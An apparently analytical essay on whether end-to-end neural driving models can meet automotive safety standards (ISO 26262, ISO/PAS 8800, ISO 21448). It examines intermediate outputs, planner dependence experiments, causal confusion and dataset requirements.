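Before the annex was published, *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in cars, asked whether ISO 26262 should classify a deep neural network as a software unit or a component, and what complete test coverage would mean for a network. One answer is to count the neurons or layers that the tests activate, but *DeepKnowledge* (2024) calls it inaccurate to compare neurons to program statements, or layers to execution paths.

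In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), a safety engineer at exida, lists seven conventional techniques that do not apply directly to typical AI models, including unit testing, module testing and testing at internal interfaces. A modular end-to-end model may be an exception because it has named outputs between the sensors and the trajectory. Whether those outputs mark the boundaries of usable parts depends on what the standards require of a part.

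### Four tests for a usable part

The following list is an interpretation of what a part needs under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 before a team can usefully allocate a safety requirement to it. None of the four standards contains this list.

| Test | Why the standards need it | Example with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| The output has a defined meaning | A requirement has to state something testable | The output gives the pedestrian's position in metres |
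| Engineers can test the part alone | ISO 26262 defines a software unit this way | They replay stored images and score the positions |
| Later stages depend on the output | Meeting the requirement has to help achieve the safety goal | The car brakes because the position is in the output |
| The part keeps its role after retraining | The requirement still needs an element that can fulfil it | The same output still reports pedestrians after an update |

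Engineers rarely have to think about the third test in conventional software, because they can read in the code that the planner uses the object list. With a network, they have to run experiments. They can delete a pedestrian from the network's intermediate output and see whether the car stops braking, which shows whether the planner needs that entry. They can also add a pedestrian to that output when the road is empty. If the car doesn't brake, even a perfect detector would not be enough to achieve the safety goal.

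The fourth test concerns the part's role rather than how well it performs. If a retrained detector misses more pedestrians than before, the team can find this out by repeating the old tests against the old requirement. The team can't repeat those tests if nobody can tell which output now reports pedestrians.

### A layer, a detection head and a latent interface

A layer inside a monolithic model fails the first test. Its output might be several hundred numbers with no assigned meanings. An engineer can run the layer alone and record its output, but has no specification to compare it with. The layer passes the third test because later layers depend on it, but dependence alone isn't enough.

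A detection head is the output stage that turns a network's internal features into a list of objects. The list has a defined meaning, and engineers can score it against labelled images. But the head cannot process an image without the layers before it, so any test of the head also tests all of those layers. In many designs the same layers also feed the planner, so the detector and the planner overlap. The traffic-sign detector in BSI's worked example is easier to handle because it is a separate machine learning component with its own requirements and evidence.

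A detection head passes the third test if the planner receives only its object list, because the planner then has to depend on that list. If the planner receives the shared features directly instead, the detection head is a side branch, and a team could disconnect it from the finished network without changing the trajectory.

A latent interface is a set of learned features that one stage passes to the next. A common form is a grid representing the road from above, where each cell holds features for one patch of ground. An engineer knows which patch a cell covers but not what its feature values mean. A requirement such as "the cells 25 m ahead shall represent a pedestrian" is therefore not testable until someone defines which feature values represent a pedestrian.

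Developers can train a second, small network to detect pedestrians from the driving network's feature grid. If it succeeds, the grid contains information about pedestrians, but the planner may not use that information.

### Early evidence on intermediate outputs

Much of the work on modular end-to-end models starts from UniAD, a 2023 network that trains perception, prediction and planning together. Its developers supported the design with ablations, retraining the network without some of the tasks and comparing the results. These ablations can show that learning to detect objects helps the network learn to plan, but not that the finished planner uses the detected objects, because the extra task may only have improved the features that both stages share.

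The measurements had a weakness too. Researchers mostly scored such planners open-loop, comparing the planned trajectory with the one a human driver took in a recording, without executing the plan. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) showed that these scores depend mainly on ego status, the car's own current motion. According to the summary of this result in *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), removing the perception input left the scores almost unchanged.

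The example of the car travelling at 13.9 m/s shows why. A planner that ignores the cameras and keeps the same speed and direction predicts a position 41.7 m ahead after three seconds. This is close to what the human driver did in most recorded scenes, so the average error is small even though the planner drives into the pedestrian in the scene that has one.

Closed-loop tests, in which the planner controls a simulated car, gave a different result. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) report in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that UniAD successfully completed 16.4% (36) of the 220 short simulated routes in Bench2Drive. The score alone can't establish whether the planner ignored its own detections or used them badly, but it makes early open-loop results poor evidence for the third test.

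### What a planner looks at

Holtz and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics studied a latent interface directly. Their network turns the images from six cameras into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, and the planner can use any of them. In one experiment, they hid the outermost 20% of cells on each side from a trained planner without retraining it. They then made further changes to the interface, retraining the planner each time.

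| Interface to the planner | Number of cells or patches | Routes completed | Average open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| Sides hidden after training | 6,000 | 41.4% | 1.45 m |
| Sides hidden during training too | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| Each 2 × 2 group of cells combined | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| Each 4 × 4 group combined | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| Each 5 × 5 group combined | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

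The second row is the most useful for the third test. The weights were the same as in the first row, but the planner drove better with less information, so it must have depended on cells at the edges that made its driving worse. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner had memorised landmarks from the training routes. The open-loop error was the same in both rows, so a team that measured only this error would not have noticed the problem.

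They also plotted which cells the planner gave most weight to, in what are called attention maps. With the full grid, the maps show strong peaks in distant, hidden or irrelevant places. In one scene the planner gave a traffic light a lot of weight, but the car still ran the red light. In another it gave almost no weight to oncoming traffic. ISO's 2024 draft has a section on "Attention or saliency maps" among its training safety measures, but the red-light scene shows that such a map doesn't prove the planner responds correctly to what it attends to.

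The network does have a detection head, which helps train the features in the grid. Holtz and colleagues left out the other intermediate tasks used in earlier designs because they slowed training and, in initial tests, did not clearly improve closed-loop driving. The network is based on ParaDrive, in which the planner works independently of these tasks. Adding a pedestrian to the object list by hand would not change the trajectory, so the list fails the third test by design.

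This limits a common argument for intermediate outputs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes a planner from Uber's self-driving group that also outputs perception results, and calls such interpretable outputs indispensable for diagnosing system failures. They can help, but if the planner does not use the object list as an input, a pedestrian on the list shows only that the shared features contained enough information to detect the person.

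### Deleting one road user at a time

Guo and colleagues, from the carmaker Geely's research institute and the Xinwei Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran a more direct version of the deletion experiment. They used SparseDrive, a publicly available planner with 86 million parameters that represents each detected road user as a separate set of features. Across 81 recorded moments from the nuScenes driving dataset, they tested 4,016 detected road users. For each one, they set its features to zero, reran only the planning stage and measured how far the trajectory moved.

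They needed a way to decide which road users ought to matter, so they calculated a relevance score from 0 to 1:

relevance = detection confidence × the larger of (overlap with the car's path, urgency) × class weight

Urgency rises as the time to collision shortens, and the class weight is higher for people than for vehicles. Road users scoring at least 0.6 counted as relevant, and those scoring below 0.2 counted as irrelevant.

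On average, deleting a relevant road user moved SparseDrive's planned trajectory 9.5 times as far as deleting an irrelevant one. This is good evidence that the planner uses its detections. But in individual scenes, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the trajectory as much as a relevant one. An average is also a weak basis for a safety requirement, because a planner could respond strongly to vehicles ahead but not to some pedestrians.

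The experiment has other limits. Guo and colleagues cleared the planner's memory before each scene, while a car on the road also uses information from a moment earlier. They deleted internal features, so the result doesn't show that the planner would respond if an engineer corrected a position in the readable object list. The audit also leaves out pedestrians the detector missed, because they have no features to delete.

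Using the relevance score can also penalise careful driving. Suppose a child is standing still on the pavement, 4 m from the car's path. The overlap and urgency are both 0, so the relevance is 0 whatever the class weight. If the planner slows down in case the child runs out, the audit may treat this as a spurious reaction. Guo and colleagues also propose deleting such road users from the planner's input while the car is driving. Their rule against deleting anyone with a high relevance score would not protect this child.

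They tested the audit itself on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner they had programmed to brake for mailboxes and billboards. The audit found 89% of these planted errors, and 95% of its flags were correct. Flagging objects only by how far their deletion moved the trajectory found 92% of the errors, but only 34% of those flags were correct, because genuine hazards also move the trajectory. A team applying the third test therefore needs an independent definition of what the planner should respond to, which is close to writing a requirement for the planner.

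### Training the planner to depend on perception

Some developers try to build this dependence into the network. *CausalVAD* (2026) argues that standard training objectives limit how well a network learns causal relationships between its modules, and changes the training to correct for misleading associations. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) feeds features of individual objects to the planner and also uses the network's own perception outputs as training signals for the plan. For example, if the network has detected a parked van, training can penalise a trajectory that passes through it.

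This should make the planner more likely to act on the object list, and a deletion experiment could show by how much. However, the planner still receives learned features along with the readable outputs. The training signals also depend on the network's own detections, so if it misses a pedestrian during training, the signal from that scene marks the pedestrian's position as free space.

*Perception in Plan* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its network builds the trajectory step by step and runs perception at each step, concentrating on the areas near candidate trajectories. The planner clearly depends on perception here, but engineers would find it harder to test perception alone, because its focus changes with the candidate trajectories. The requirement "report any pedestrian within 0.50 s" would have to specify candidate trajectories as well as a scene.

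### Written reasoning

A vision-language-action model uses camera images, and often an instruction, to produce a trajectory. Some of these models first generate a short explanation, such as "A pedestrian is in the lane, so I will stop." This text seems ideal as an intermediate output because anyone can read it.

The text passes the first test only in part. Engineers can check "a pedestrian is in the lane" against the scene, but "proceed with caution" has no measurable content. A team could require the model to use a fixed vocabulary with distances and speeds, which would make the text resemble an object list. Engineers can also check the text for many scenes without looking at the trajectory, but this tests most of the network at once.

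Agreement between the text and the trajectory is not enough for the third test. The model may derive both from the same internal features, in which case they agree although neither influences the other. Suppose the text says the car will stop in 1,000 scenes and the trajectory stops in 950 of them. An engineer then replaces each explanation with "The road is clear" and lets the model continue from there. If only 50 trajectories change, the text was mostly a commentary on a decision that the model made in another way. If 900 change, the model does use the text, and a wrong sentence about a clear road is then a hazard that the team has to analyse. (These figures are illustrative.)

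A high driving score can't replace this experiment. In Holtz and colleagues' comparison, SimLingo, which was trained with language labels, completed 67.3% of the Bench2Drive routes, while their own best model, trained without them, completed 72.7%. The two models used different cameras and training routes, so the comparison doesn't show what language adds. It also doesn't show whether SimLingo's explanations affect its driving.

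After retraining, a model can still write fluent explanations while depending on them less, so the team would need to repeat the replacement experiment for each new version.

### What survives retraining

Salay and colleagues' argument against end-to-end learning relied on the claim that a network's internal structure emerges during training and could change arbitrarily with a slightly different training set.

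Swapping two neurons in an ordinary layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the function the network computes exactly the same. A layer of ten neurons therefore has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Training from a different random starting point need not produce the same ordering, so a requirement allocated to "neuron 7" could refer to something else after every update.

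This doesn't prove that larger functions also change location between networks. Two networks could order their neurons differently and still both detect lanes in an early layer and pedestrians in a later one. To find out, researchers have to train several networks of the same design on the same data, from different random starting weights, and compare how they work.

The experiments on driving planners described above do not do this. Guo and colleagues examined one trained copy of SparseDrive. Holtz and colleagues ran some of their tests three times, but they did so to account for randomness in the simulator. Their results do show that more data can add new behaviour to the same design. Their model did not give way to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind when trained on a smaller set of routes, but did when trained on more. The share of completed routes also rose each time they doubled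 the training data, so retraining changed the driving in a fairly orderly way overall. Neither finding shows what happened to the structure inside the network.

The claim is therefore well founded for single neurons but still open for larger internal functions of driving networks. It applies much less to outputs trained on labels. Each time a team retrains a detection head, the same output is trained to predict pedestrian positions, so it keeps its role even if all the weights change.

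Joint training can still distort a labelled output. Suppose the planner tends to brake slightly too late. Training could correct this in the planner, or it could make the detector report pedestrians 1 m closer than they are. Either change improves the trajectory, and only the detection labels discourage the second. The team should therefore remeasure the detector's position errors after each round of training.

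How much the planner depends on a detection is less certain than what the detection means, because the training data usually has no label for how much to rely on it. A team could train ten copies of the network and run the deletion experiment on each. If all ten passed, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of future copies would pass, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. It makes more sense to repeat the experiment on the copy that goes into the cars.

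Another option is to stop retraining part of the network. In most of their experiments, Holtz and colleagues first trained the stage that produces the grid, then froze it while they trained the planner. A frozen stage gives the same output for the same image after any change to the planner, so its earlier test results still apply.

### Which designs contain usable parts

The table applies the four tests to the designs above. "Partly" means that the answer depends on details of the design or that engineers can test only some of what they need.

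| Design | Defined meaning | Testable alone | Planner depends on it | Role survives retraining | Use under the standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of a monolithic model | No | No | Yes | No | None as a separate part |
| Latent grid between perception and planner | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only if frozen | Diagnostic |
| Detection head on a side branch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Diagnostic |
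| Object features plus a readable list | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Diagnostic, unless experiments establish the dependence |
| Written reasoning before the trajectory | Partly | Partly | Needs an experiment | Partly | Diagnostic |
| Readable object list as the planner's only view of the scene | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can carry an allocated requirement |

Only the last design clearly passes all four tests. Developers can still train it end to end, because positions and speeds are numbers through which training can pass corrections from the planner back to the detector. After training, a team could allocate the 0.50 s limit to perception and verify sensing and planning separately under ISO 21448, much as it would for a modular stack. The planner must still pass the experiment in which engineers add a pedestrian, because it could use its only source of information incorrectly.

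The planner doesn't receive any information that the list leaves out. Holtz and colleagues name information loss between modules as one reason developers moved away from predefined interfaces. If the list has no entry for a ball rolling into the road, the planner can't slow down for the child who may follow it. Their results show that a narrower interface can improve driving, but the interface they tested still consisted of learned features that nobody could read.

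A detector can also be usable without being independent of other detectors. Two detectors that share layers could each be assigned a requirement, but a development team could not justify ASIL decomposition between them. The sensors in the design by Kirchner and colleagues, which share an image encoder, are an example.

For the other designs, the safety requirement stays with the whole network. Intermediate outputs can still help a team find triggering conditions. For example, if a detection head repeatedly loses pedestrians when the sun is low, the team knows to test those scenes with the whole car. The evidence that the car brakes in time comes from those tests.

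## Can data requirements replace requirements on components?

In most end-to-end designs, safety requirements cannot be assigned to any internal part, so they apply to the network as a whole. A team can still write requirements on the training data, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on how to do this. If data requirements could replace separate requirements on perception and planning, a monolithic model would fit the standards much better.

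### Why a training set is not a specification

The V-model in ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and can check each refinement against its specification. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues pointed out this assumption in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), and Salay and colleagues applied the point to machine learning. A brake controller's specification gives the correct braking force for any pedal position, but a training set of 50,000 labelled images gives the correct label only for those images.

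Training doesn't count as verification either. Salay and colleagues note that a trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Good results on the training images show only that the training worked, so the team needs separate data to check whether the network meets its requirement.

Nobody can completely specify the task of detecting all pedestrians, the example used earlier. Salay and colleagues say this is because "pedestrian" is a human category, and rules seem to define such categories only partly, so people also need examples. A rule like "an upright figure with two legs" leaves out a person in a wheelchair and includes a mannequin. Salay and colleagues also report an argument by Spanfelner and colleagues that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable".

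Engineers can still write a requirement to identify pedestrians, which is abstract but complete, and trace it to a hazard. They can also specify precisely what data to collect and check the collected data against that specification. Since no dataset contains every possible input, Salay and colleagues suggest using coverage as a substitute for completeness, as software testers do. They doubt that better data alone could make the error rate low enough for high ASILs, because the number of possible inputs grows too quickly with the number of features.

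### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 turns this idea into a process. The clause is behind ISO's paywall, but Hawkins lists its requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm apply it.

The dataset has its own V-model. A team writes dataset requirements, designs the dataset, and then collects, generates and labels the data. Verification checks the dataset against those requirements, and validation checks whether it suits the intended use. Maintenance continues while the cars are on the road, because new vehicles and road layouts can make old data less representative.

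Dataset safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's nineteen pages in ISO's August 2024 draft, more than any other step. The team looks for dataset insufficiencies, meaning gaps or errors in the data that could cause the AI system to violate a safety requirement. It must also find their root causes and specify countermeasures. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest familiar methods for this, including fault trees and FMEA. For example, a fault tree could trace a pedestrian missed at night to a shortage of night images, and that shortage to collection drives that always ended at 6 p.m. Its branches are properties of the data, so the team can draw it without knowing anything about the network's structure.

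The analysis uses a list of safety properties, such as accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence. Independence means that information must not leak from the training data into the test data. If a team splits alternate frames of one video between the two sets, the test images are nearly identical to images the network was trained on. Using the same streets in both sets causes a similar problem. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public mapping datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which scores fell significantly once the researchers separated the sets by location.

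Finally, the team has to link dataset requirements to AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes this link as two-way. A requirement to detect pedestrians in low sun might lead to a requirement for 5,000 images of people in glare. If the team later considers deleting those images, it can see which safety requirement they support.

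A dataset can pass its checks without being good enough. One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is that a dataset contain at least 10,000 fully annotated images, so a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails. The test is objective, but it doesn't show that 10,000 images are sufficient. Abbaspour and colleagues ask reviewers to ensure that the number is statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but their worked case contains no calculation.

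### A stop sign within 80 metres

Hawkins's example for BSI shows the whole chain. To turn the acceptable number of missed stop signs into requirements on the detector, engineers consider how many frames the decision software needs, how fast the car may be going and how well it brakes on a poor road. They arrive at two requirements on correct detection:

- It must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames in which there is one within 80 m on the planned path.
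- It must place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

A third requirement, read most naturally, limits false detections to less than 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, this could still mean nearly 360 false detections an hour, so the decision software must not stop the car because of a detection in a single frame. The detector's requirements therefore make sense only together with the software that uses its output.

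The team combines the three requirements into one score for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes overlap the labelled ones. Hawkins says the team must justify that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, which is difficult. For example, a network that finds 92% of signs, places its boxes well and never reports a false sign scores about 0.92, so it passes the combined test but fails the 95% requirement.

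Hawkins then derives data requirements under four headings.

| Criterion | Data requirement | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images match the car's camera, and the signs are used on UK roads | Removed irrelevant signs, because the images came from Germany |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labelling staff and checked random samples |
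| Balance | Every UK sign has the same number of samples | Merged rare wildlife signs into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | The data covers every viable combination of the listed conditions | Found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

All four criteria require the detector's output to have a defined meaning. For example, a box is accurate if it encloses the sign, and a set is balanced if it has equal numbers of each kind of sign. The data requirements also do not replace the requirement on the detector. The team trained many candidate networks and kept only those that met the 0.90 threshold on internal test data. Other people then prepared separate verification data for the selected network.

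### Counting the combinations

The completeness requirement refers to a short list of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The number of combinations is:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

Hawkins applies completeness to all 43 classes of sign, which makes 74,304 combinations. The full dataset has about 52,000 images, so it can include every viable combination only if at least 30% of the combinations are unviable. Some probably are, such as dense fog with direct glare from the sun. But a balanced set would have about 1,200 images of stop signs, and the team reserves 20% for internal testing, which leaves fewer than 1,000 development images for up to 1,728 combinations.

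One image per combination would also provide very little evidence about performance. Sixty frames without a miss support the 95% requirement, and to have that many for each combination, the team would need 103,680 frames of stop signs alone.

The team could relax the rule and require the data to cover only every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign. Twenty-five well-chosen images per class are enough to cover every pair, or 1,075 for all 43 classes. However, such a dataset might miss difficult combinations of three, such as the scene with fog, low light and a partly hidden sign that domain experts in Hawkins's example suggested adding to the verification data.

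Synthetic images can fill many of the gaps. Hawkins's team used simple mathematical models to simulate fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then checked random samples. The evidence depends partly on the generator. If it adds raindrops but not the blur they cause on a lens, the dataset will look complete but contain no realistic images from a wet lens. In a separate robustness test, the selected network kept its required precision up to a haze level of 0.5, but the team would have to know how much real fog that level represents to interpret this result.

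A rule that strains the data for a sign detector with six conditions will be much harder to satisfy for a network that drives.

### When the label is a trajectory

Abbaspour and colleagues name an end-to-end driving system as their main use case, but their worked examples concern semantic segmentation, in which a network labels regions of an image. Their example requirements specify the number of annotated images and how much of a pedestrian may be hidden. They don't explain what requirements a recorded trajectory should meet.

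*PAVE* (2025), a dataset of production vehicles on real roads, defines an end-to-end dataset as one with both raw sensor data and continuous trajectories. When a model learns from recorded human driving, the label is the driver's trajectory, which contains no bounding boxes around pedestrians and doesn't record why the driver slowed down.

Suppose a driver slows from 50 to 30 km/h beside a parked van. The driver may have seen a child, may be about to turn, or may just be cautious. *CausalDrive* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a weakness of direct imitation, because different combinations of intention and driving style can produce similar trajectories. It trains the network on intention and style separately. This makes the label more informative, but a label that records an intention to slow down still doesn't show whether a child was the reason.

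Accuracy becomes ambiguous too. A satellite positioning system might record a path to within 10 cm, but the driving it records may still be a bad example. A driver may brake too late, for instance, and avoid a collision only because the pedestrian jumps back. Two good labels can also conflict. If one driver passes an obstacle 1.5 m to the left and another 1.5 m to the right, a network trained to minimise average squared error may predict a path between the two, straight into the obstacle. Developers can avoid this by having the network predict several possible trajectories, but not by removing wrong labels, because neither label is wrong.

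To balance the training data, the team has to decide what to count. In the stop-sign example it can count signs of each class, but trajectories have no such natural unit. At ten frames a second, 1,000 hours of driving produce 36 million frames. If the recordings include 100 emergency stops of three seconds each, the stops fill 3,000 frames, or one in 12,000. A network that never brakes hard would match the driver's choice of whether to brake hard in 99.99% of frames. If the team instead makes emergency stops half of the training data, the network may learn to brake hard when nothing is there.

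Completeness grows out of reach quickly. Without damage to signs, the earlier list gives 576 combinations of weather, light and obscuration. Five values each for the pedestrian's distance, position across the road and walking speed, and for the car's own speed, raise this to:

576 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 360,000

Adding a second pedestrian with a distance, position and speed raises the count to 45 million. Each case also covers only a single moment, but the right trajectory can depend on what happened a few seconds earlier.

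The table compares the two traces from safety requirement to label.

| Step | Stop-sign detector | Model trained on human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Miss very few stop signs | Do not hit pedestrians |
| Acceptable output | A box around the sign | Any trajectory that safely avoids the pedestrian |
| Label | The box that a person drew | The one trajectory that the driver took |
| Training error | A missing or misplaced box | Distance from the driver's trajectory |

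In an end-to-end driving model, safety requirements cannot be traced from the acceptable output to the training label. For a sign detector, the labelled box around a sign is also the output that the safety requirement calls for. An end-to-end model is instead trained on a driver's path, which is only one of many safe paths, and a small deviation from it can be harmless or fatal depending on where a pedestrian is.

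A team can restore part of the traceability by selecting recordings. It could require 3,000 encounters in which a pedestrian enters the car's path and the driver stops at least 1 m away. Each recording is then an example of good driving, and the requirement clearly relates to "do not hit pedestrians". Abbaspour and colleagues also describe "chain of causation" annotations, which link evidence in the scene to the driving decision. With both measures, a team could probably satisfy the wording of the traceability requirement, but it would still have to find out whether the network brakes because of the pedestrian.

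### Learning from the brake light

Imitation can fail even when every label is correct. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a standard example in which the training images show the dashboard as well as the road. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on an indicator light. The network may learn to brake when the light is on. Researchers call this causal confusion.

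Ordinary scores can fail to reveal the problem. For example, suppose the driver brakes for 30 frames of a ten-second, 100-frame recording, and the light follows one frame behind. A network that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only in the first braking frame and the first frame after braking ends, so it agrees with the driver in 98 of 100 frames. When this network controls a car, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

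More data of the same kind doesn't help, since the light follows the braking in every recording. A network could still learn this rule from a dataset that is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete by any of the definitions above. Matched scenes help with some other false clues. If a network has learned to stop for zebra crossings instead of people, the team can add scenes where the driver continues over an empty crossing. Matched scenes don't help with the brake light, because it stays off when the driver doesn't brake and so still matches the braking.

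Covering the dashboard solves the textbook case, but a car's recent speed contains much of the same information, and a planner often needs it. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* lists several remedies. ChauffeurNet, an early imitation-learning planner, randomly withholds the car's past motion during training. DriveAdapter trains a planner on correct information about the scene, then adapts a perception network's output to it. RAD lets the network drive in reconstructed scenes and uses rewards to teach it which events matter. These three remedies change how the network learns or what it receives, so a team would record them as development measures under ISO/PAS 8800, and a dataset requirement alone would not lead to them.

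*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls causal confusion an open challenge for end-to-end driving, despite several attempts to separate causes from coincidences. Models that use language have done better in closed-loop tests, but according to the paper, it is unclear whether they reason about causes or have learned new shortcuts from the text. Standard driving scores can't distinguish causal reasoning from such shortcuts.

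### Does an end-to-end model need more examples?

Salay and colleagues cited a theoretical argument that end-to-end training can need exponentially more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua made this argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Both worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems.

They first consider testing a finished system and reach much the same result as the rule in ISO 21448's annex. If ε is the acceptable chance of failure per example, testing the whole system takes on the order of 1/ε examples. They add that training is likely to take several orders of magnitude more.

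The second step divides a dangerous event into parts. Consider a car that fails to respond to a vehicle directly ahead:

chance of a dangerous miss = chance that a vehicle is in a dangerous position × chance of missing it there

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that a detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than vehicles in general, because the dangerous ones are close and easy to see. The team can then test the detector on every vehicle in every image, including harmless ones at the roadside. Redundant detectors add further factors. With three factors of one in a million each, and an allowance of 10% per factor for imperfect independence, the combined chance is:

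1.1³ × (10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

Under the rule in ISO 21448's annex, testing one factor takes about 3 million examples, while testing the combined rate directly would take more than 10¹⁸. The reduction grows exponentially with the number of factors.

A trajectory model loses some of this saving because testers can tell whether it has detected a vehicle only when it has to react. If one visible pedestrian in 100 steps into the road, a detector gets 100 test cases for every one that a trajectory model gets. A team can still measure separately how often dangerous situations arise and how the whole car responds to them, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues do.

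The assumptions matter as much as the calculation. Close vehicles are usually easier to detect, but an overturned lorry across the lane is both close and unlike the vehicles in the training data. The 10% allowance also needs evidence. Testing for independence can take as many encounters as testing the whole car.

The final assumption matters most for ISO 21448. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound for the complete system includes the chance that the system fails even though every module has worked properly. They give a sudden tyre explosion as an example and assume that such events are rare enough to ignore. But this term also includes mistakes in the specification. A detector may report every pedestrian and a planner may follow all its rules, and the car can still hit a child because nobody specified that it should slow down for a ball. To show by testing alone that such failures happen less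 than once in a billion examples, the team again needs about 3 billion examples, with or without modules.

Later theoretical results are mixed, and they don't apply directly to driving because they concern models that apply one learned step repeatedly, as a language model does when it writes a chain of reasoning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports that the number of examples needed for end-to-end training grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the examples also show the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a worst case in which end-to-end training can't avoid the proportional growth. By contrast, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the end-to-end task needs no examples, although learning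 the single step needs many.

These results support labelling intermediate outputs, as developers of modular end-to-end models already do. They don't show that end-to-end driving needs exponentially more training data in general. The 2016 argument is stronger when applied to testing, because a developer of a modular system can use knowledge about its parts that a developer of a monolithic model lacks.

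### Pretrained weights and simulated roads

Hawkins's team started training its detector from the weights of an autonomous truck's perception system, and argued that the two driving environments were similar enough to justify this. Developers of driving models that use language often start with a network that another company trained on billions of images and sentences from the internet.

According to Hawkins, Clause 11 requires a lifecycle for "the datasets used in the development of the AI system". Read literally, this could include the data used to produce pretrained weights. A carmaker that downloads a pretrained network usually can't inspect that data, let alone relabel it or remove irrelevant road signs. ISO's 2024 draft has a short section on transfer learning, but the text is paywalled, so it is unclear whether the section offers an exemption.

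The most immediate problem is that the test data may not be independent of the pretraining data. If the pretraining data includes videos of the team's test streets, the model may perform better in the tests than it would on streets it wasn't trained on. Abbaspour and colleagues mention membership inference, which estimates from a model's responses whether it was trained on a particular example, as a proposed check for this contamination. Recording new test scenes after the developer has finished pretraining is simpler and more reliable.

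Simulation has different strengths. Labels come from the simulator's record of where every pedestrian is, so they contain no human mistakes, and engineers can repeat each scene exactly. Abbaspour and colleagues rate two driving simulators as strong on traceability and verifiability, but leave completeness and representativeness to the user. If a team never simulates a pedestrian walking backwards, for example, the simulator does not flag the missing case.

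Even scenes copied from reality change slightly in a simulator. For *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulation benchmark, researchers rebuilt 800 real traffic scenes and drove the simulated car along its original path. The available vehicle models didn't always have the right dimensions, so the researchers adjusted the labelled boxes. If a simulated van is 20 cm too wide, a recorded path that left a 1 m gap leaves about 90 cm, and the network learns from the smaller gap.

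*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* says that the dataset guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 applies to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. The dataset guidance, like the guidance on deriving safety requirements, therefore seems to leave out methods such as RAD, which learn from rewards in simulation.

### Specifying data by behaviour

Supporters of end-to-end driving can reply that data requirements don't need to mention perception or planning. A team could require 3,000 encounters with a pedestrian in the car's path for each type of road and weather, and count an encounter as passed if the car stops at least 1 m away. This requirement has a clear meaning for any architecture, and the team can trace it directly to "do not hit pedestrians". It works well for test data, where the team checks only what the car did, but less well for training data, because the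 network can still learn from the same encounters to stop for the wrong reason.

Current benchmarks show that such tests are practical, but they are too small to demonstrate very low failure rates. If a car passed all 800 DriveE2E scenes, and the scenes were a random sample of the traffic it will meet, the team could claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.4%, whereas the earlier target for pedestrians was 1 in 10 million. PAVE applies the same approach to production vehicles, using recorded trajectories to compare how different brands and models behave in traffic without access to their software.

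Large fleets can collect data much faster. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Suppose a million customers' cars each drive for one hour a day and meet ten pedestrians they must brake for. They would record 30 million encounters in three days. At the same hourly rate, the earlier test fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years. A developer with a large fleet could repeat the data collection for each new version of the network.

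If a supervising driver brakes first in those encounters, nobody knows whether the network would have stopped the car in time. Running the network in the background while a person drives avoids the risk, but its plans then never affect the car, which can be misleading, as the brake-light example shows. Letting the network drive unsupervised would produce the right evidence, but only after exposing the public to the risk the team wanted to measure.

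Fleet data is more convincing as a way to find gaps. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a separate "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and sends the flagged scenes to a simulator for further training. This fits the iterative lifecycle in Clause 11 and needs no access to the driving network's internal parts. But it depends on the critic detecting what the driving network missed, such as a pedestrian. The team must also keep some flagged scenes out of training, because a scene used to correct the network is no longer independent evidence that the correction worked.

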